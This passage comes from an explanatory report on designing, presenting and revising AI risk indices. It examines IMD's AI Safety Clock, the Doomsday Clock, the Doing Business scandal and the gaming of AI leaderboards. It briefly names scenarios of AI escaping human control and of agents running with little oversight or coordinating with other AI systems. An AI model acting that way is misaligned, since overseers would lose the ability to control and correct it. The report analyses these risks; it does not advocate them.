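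People could interpret METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic has roughly doubled in speed differently. An American official might see a growing lead over China, while a Chinese official might see a reason to hurry. Someone worried about losing control of AI would probably consider it bad news whichever country was ahead.

In the invented index, the safeguards gap narrows each year by as much as rivalry rises. If the safeguards are national defences that alarm other governments, they may have caused some of the rise in rivalry. A minister who responded to the index by building more defences could then raise rivalry again and leave the total unchanged.

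Builders can reduce the problem by choosing safeguards that don't threaten anyone. Fixing flaws in software that both countries use protects both. A shared limit like the one Pachocki proposes could also protect both. Under it, companies would hold back more powerful models until they could monitor them well enough. Where the direction is disputed, experts from each country could score the indicator separately, and builders could publish both scores.

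Measuring defences the same way every year would reliably show any improvement, but not whether that improvement should raise or lower the risk score.

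## Publishing, reading and revising the score

Builders who have a total still have to decide how to show it, and the form affects what readers conclude. With equal weights, an arithmetic mean and capability on its logarithmic scale, the invented index could appear in any of these ways:

| Form | Year 2 | Year 3 | What readers are likely to infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number | 50 | 53.3 | Risk rose a little, and somebody can measure it to a tenth of a point |
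| Grade (five equal bands, A is safest) | C | C | Nothing changed |
| Clock (one hour long) | 30 minutes to midnight | 28 minutes to midnight | Time is running out |
| Profile | All four dimensions at 50 | Capability 83, rivalry 75, incidents 30, safeguards gap 25 | Two things got worse and two got better |

A single number tempts people to calculate that risk rose by about 7%, although zero on this index doesn't mean no risk.

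Letter grades avoid the decimals, but readers may take a C as a pass, as it usually is in school, and nobody has established what level of AI risk should count as a pass.

The clock is the only one of these forms with an endpoint. Clock hands normally move one way, so readers tend to see a countdown even if the people who set the clock can turn it back.

A profile of the dimension scores is the most informative format, especially with ranges. In the eight versions of the invented index, the change from Year 2 to Year 3 ran from −8.9 to +6.5 points, so an accurate caption would state that the total may have risen or fallen. With a profile, though, journalists who need a headline may pick the most alarming dimension. The best compromise is probably to lead with the profile and print the total underneath with its range.

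### The IMD AI Safety Clock

IMD's clock is about "uncontrolled artificial general intelligence", meaning AI systems that act without human oversight and could do significant harm. It has three factors: sophistication (how well AI reasons and solves problems), autonomy (how far it acts without people) and execution (how much it can do in the outside world, such as through infrastructure or weapons). IMD treats these as joint conditions, since even a sophisticated and autonomous AI poses a limited risk if it can't carry out its plans.

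The clock has moved four times, always towards midnight:

| Date | Minutes to midnight | Some of IMD's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 29 | Rapid advances in language models, early signs of AI agents |
| December 2024 | 26 | Breakthroughs in agents, open-source models, ties with the defence industry |
| February 2025 | 24 | Cheap open models, more agents, deregulation |
| September 2025 | 20 | GPT-5, agents across large companies, AI weapons |
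| March 2026 | 18 | Four leading models in 25 days, agents in everyday software, military AI |

IMD's page still shows 18 minutes. IMD has no fixed timetable for updates, so readers can't tell whether its staff think the risk has been steady since March or haven't reviewed it.

IMD's published method mostly describes its inputs. A dashboard tracks more than 1,000 websites and 3,470 news feeds, and IMD combines the results with desk research and expert opinion. Outsiders can check the dates, the readings and many of the events that IMD cites. But IMD publishes no scores for the three factors, no weights and no rule for converting them into minutes, so nobody else can calculate the reading.

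The missing rule for combining the factors matters because the choice of rule can shift the clock by more than its whole move in March 2026. The clock runs from 11 pm to midnight (IMD, 2024), so 18 minutes to midnight would be 70% of the way. Suppose the three factors scored 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 (invented figures). Their arithmetic mean is 0.7, which gives 18 minutes to midnight. Their geometric mean, which is better suited to conditions that must all hold, is 0.66 and gives 20.4 minutes, a difference of 2.4 minutes.

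The written reasons also don't determine how large a move should be. IMD (2025) justified the September 2025 move partly by saying that agents had gone from experiments to mainstream use. IMD (2026) then described the same transition, in nearly the same words, as the defining change of the following six months. Other items in the 2026 announcement, such as job cuts at the payments company Block, have no obvious connection to AI escaping human control.

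The effect of regulation on the clock is also hard to trace. IMD's *AI on the brink* (2024) explains that meaningful safeguards move the clock back. It says the EU's AI Act had done so, while the veto of a California safety bill had moved it forward. Yet no published reading has been further from midnight than the one before. The EU began enforcing the Act during the period that the March 2026 move covers, but IMD published only the net result, so the Act may have offset several minutes or none.

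Michael Wade, who created the clock, wrote in Time that it was "based on hard data" and that 29 minutes meant the world was "about halfway there". Gizmodo's *For the Love of God, Stop Making Inscrutable Doomsday Clocks* objected that the clock lacked scientific backing and that Wade's position depended on money from a subsidiary of NEOM, Saudi Arabia's planned desert city. Readers should know about the funding, but the missing formula is the bigger problem, because it would remain a problem whoever funded the clock. IMD could fix much of that problem by publishing three factor scores with each reading.

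IMD lists some signals to watch for the clock's next move, including agents that run continuously across organisations with little oversight and models that coordinate with other AI systems. The list is useful, but IMD doesn't say how much of either would move the clock, or how far it would move.

### The Doomsday Clock

IMD took the idea from the Doomsday Clock, which the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists has published since 1947. On January 27, 2026, the Bulletin's Science and Security Board moved the clock from 89 to 85 seconds to midnight. The Bulletin's *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (2026) lists nuclear arms, climate change, biological threats and AI among the reasons. Its *Disruptive technologies* (2026) describes concerns about AI that include overreliance on opaque systems in nuclear command and the spread of false information. The Bulletin doesn't say how many of the four seconds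 AI accounts for, so the clock can't serve as an index of AI risk.

Minutes on the Doomsday Clock and IMD's clock aren't comparable. The Doomsday Clock's safest setting was 17 minutes to midnight, in 1991, when the Cold War was ending. Every reading of IMD's clock has been further from midnight than that, so someone who knows only the Doomsday Clock could reasonably take a reading of 18 minutes to mean that the risk is very low.

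Scientific American's *It's Doomsday Clock Time Again* accuses the Doomsday Clock of "faux precision" and notes that the artist who drew it first set it to seven minutes to midnight because "it looked good to my eye". Rühle (2017), in *The Trouble with Doomsday*, objects to combining threats as different as cyberattacks and nuclear war in one reading. The National Interest's *Time to Nuke the Doomsday Clock* argues that nuclear danger was greater in the 1960s and 1970s, with near-disasters in Berlin and Cuba, although the clock then stood between seven and twelve minutes to midnight.

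The Bulletin says it sets the Doomsday Clock by judgement. Rachel Bronson, then the Bulletin's president, told The Walrus in *The Doomsday Clock* that nobody feeds data into a computer to get the time, and that the board judges whether humanity is safer or at greater risk than in earlier years. In Esquire Singapore's *The Truth Behind the Doomsday Clock*, she describes asking experts to "set aside all nuance" and say whether things are getting better or worse. Kennette Benedict, a former director, compared the board to a doctor who looks at test results and also talks to the patient, in an essay republished by TRANSCEND Media Service as *Doomsday Clockwork* (2015).

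This answers the complaint about the missing formula well, and more candidly than IMD's talk of hard data, but it is a weaker answer to the complaint about history. A board that compares this year with recent years can make a small error each time, and over decades the errors can add up. The board's members have also changed, and the clock has formally covered climate change only since 2007. Such judgements support the claim that things are worse than last year much better than they support the Bulletin's description of the 2026 setting as the "closest it has ever been to catastrophe".

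The clock also reflects lasting conditions better than emergencies. Its editor didn't move it during the Cuban missile crisis, when nuclear war may have been nearest, because, Benedict explains, too little was known at the time. In 1963, after the superpowers had set up a hotline and signed a test ban treaty, the clock went back from seven minutes to midnight to twelve.

### Doing Business and the power of rankings

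Countries and companies have a reason to change their scores once an index ranks them, whereas nobody can bargain on the world's behalf over a clock that represents risk to the whole world.

The World Bank's Doing Business index ranked 190 economies by how easy their rules made it to do things such as start a company, get a building permit or pay taxes. Doshi, Kelley and Simmons (2019), in *The Power of Ranking*, found that governments changed regulations in response to the index, and that some reorganised parts of their bureaucracies to do so. India, their main case, ranked 142nd in the 2015 edition. Its government set a target of the top 50, and the country had reached 63rd by the 2020 edition. Some of the reforms were substantial, including a new bankruptcy law. But the index covered only Delhi and Mumbai, so changes in those two cities could raise the whole country's rank.

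Rankings have also influenced policy on subjects that governments would rather not discuss. In *Politics by Number* (2015), Kelley and Simmons studied the US government's yearly report on human trafficking, which sorts countries into tiers. Countries were more likely to criminalise trafficking once the report included them, and also when it put them on a watch list. Shame may not explain all of this, because the United States can restrict aid to countries in the lowest tier.

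However, changing a law is easier than changing what happens to people. *How Business Is Done in the Developing World* (Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett, 2015) compared the times that Doing Business gave for procedures such as getting a permit with the times that firms reported in surveys. The Doing Business times were a poor guide to firms' experience. A government could climb the ranking by shortening a procedure that well-connected firms had never followed.

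The World Bank suspended its Doing Business index in August 2020 after finding irregularities in the data for China, Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan. In September 2021 the law firm WilmerHale, which the Bank had hired to investigate, reported that staff had altered China's data for the 2018 edition under pressure from the Bank's leadership. The changes kept China in 78th place when it would otherwise have fallen to 85th. When the data were altered, the Bank was seeking more capital from its member governments, including China's. Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive in 2017, rejected the findings about her own role. The Bank ended the index in the same month as the report.

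The Bank had also sold governments advice on how to improve their scores. A rater that takes money from those it rates has a conflict of interest, even if every figure is correct.

All of this happened because people paid attention to the index. Its influence led to a bankruptcy law in India, and it also gave China a reason to contest a difference of seven places in the ranking.

### AI companies and governments under rating

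AI companies respond to ratings. Stanford researchers' Foundation Model Transparency Index scores developers on 100 indicators of how much they disclose. Ten companies averaged 37 points in October 2023, and 14 companies averaged 58 in May 2024. For the second edition, the researchers asked companies to submit their own reports, and each company disclosed new information on about 17 indicators on average. The new procedure and the different set of companies explain some of the increase. The new disclosures still made the companies more transparent, though that doesn't mean their models became safer.

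There is also evidence of gaming on LMArena, a website that ranks models' capability by asking users to vote for the better of two anonymous answers. Singh and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, found that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models there before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions are equally good and their scores differ only by chance, the highest score will be about two standard errors too high on average. A company that could choose its best result from many private safety tests would get the same advantage.

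Ratings of written safety policies, such as SaferAI's, are easy to influence because adding a paragraph takes a company much less work than adding a safeguard. SaferAI's help with G42's document resembles the World Bank's advisory work, although SaferAI at least disclosed its help.

There is less evidence about governments. Many of the frameworks in the Global Index on Responsible AI show no sign of implementation, so a government could probably raise its rank more by drafting another framework than by enforcing an existing one. Incident counts create a worse incentive, because a government could lower its risk score by closing its reporting office, without preventing any incidents.

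Index builders can reduce gaming by choosing indicators that are hard to improve without reducing the danger. For example, whether an outside team managed to steal a company's model is a better indicator than whether the company has a security policy. Making some tests unannounced also helps. Keeping the whole formula secret would make gaming harder too, but outsiders couldn't check the score and the publisher could cheat more easily.

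### Revising the index

An AI index will need new tests, goalposts and perhaps new dimensions every year or two, and each revision can look like a change in risk. Four rules help:

1. **Publish the data and the code.** Anyone should be able to get from the raw indicators to the total. The World Bank adopted this rule for B-READY, the successor to Doing Business, and it also dropped the single overall ranking. Where companies supply confidential data, the builders can publish the scores that depend on them and say which ones outsiders can't check.

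2. **Recompute past years when the method changes.** If the invented index's builders raised the capability ceiling to 1,024 hours but applied it only from Year 3, risk would appear to fall from 50 to 45, although with the same ceiling in both years the total doesn't change. Some old data may not exist for a new indicator, in which case the builders should score at least one year both ways and mark the break.

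A change in an index's method can be mistaken for a change in what it measures. Chile's Doing Business rank rose and fell for years, and Chilean politicians took credit and blame for the changes. Sandefur and Wadhwa (2018) found that changes in method caused most of the movement, though an external audit found no evidence of deliberate manipulation. The Foundation Model Transparency Index's average score fell to about 40 in 2025, after the researchers rewrote the indicators. Companies did disclose less in some areas, but readers can't tell how much less from the averages before and after the rewrite alone.

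3. **Keep the old versions online.** Recomputed scores benefit from hindsight, so a fair test of whether the index predicted anything needs the figures that people saw at the time. Old versions also let readers see whether revisions keep favouring the same company or country.

4. **State in advance what score would prompt what action.** Otherwise officials can wait for the number and then decide that it wasn't high enough. A government might commit itself to inspecting AI companies whenever capability is above 70 and the safeguards gap is above 50. In the invented Year 3 capability is 83.3 but the gap is 25, so there would be no inspection. A trigger based on the total is less reliable. If it were set at anything above 50, only one of the eight versions of the index would set it off in Year 3.

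The fourth rule strengthens the incentive to manipulate the score, because the score triggers inspections. The people who publish the index should therefore not order the inspections, and any company-supplied figures that determine whether an inspection happens should be checked by an outsider.

### Questions to ask of a published score

- What exactly gets the score, and which harms does it cover?
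- Could an outsider get the same number from the published data and method?
- What would make the score go down, and has it ever done so?
- Is the latest change larger than the changes that other reasonable weights or scales would produce?
- Did the method, the panel or the sources change since the last score?
- Could a company or government improve its score without reducing the danger?
- Who pays for the index, and do any of them receive a score?
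- Has anyone compared earlier scores with what happened next?
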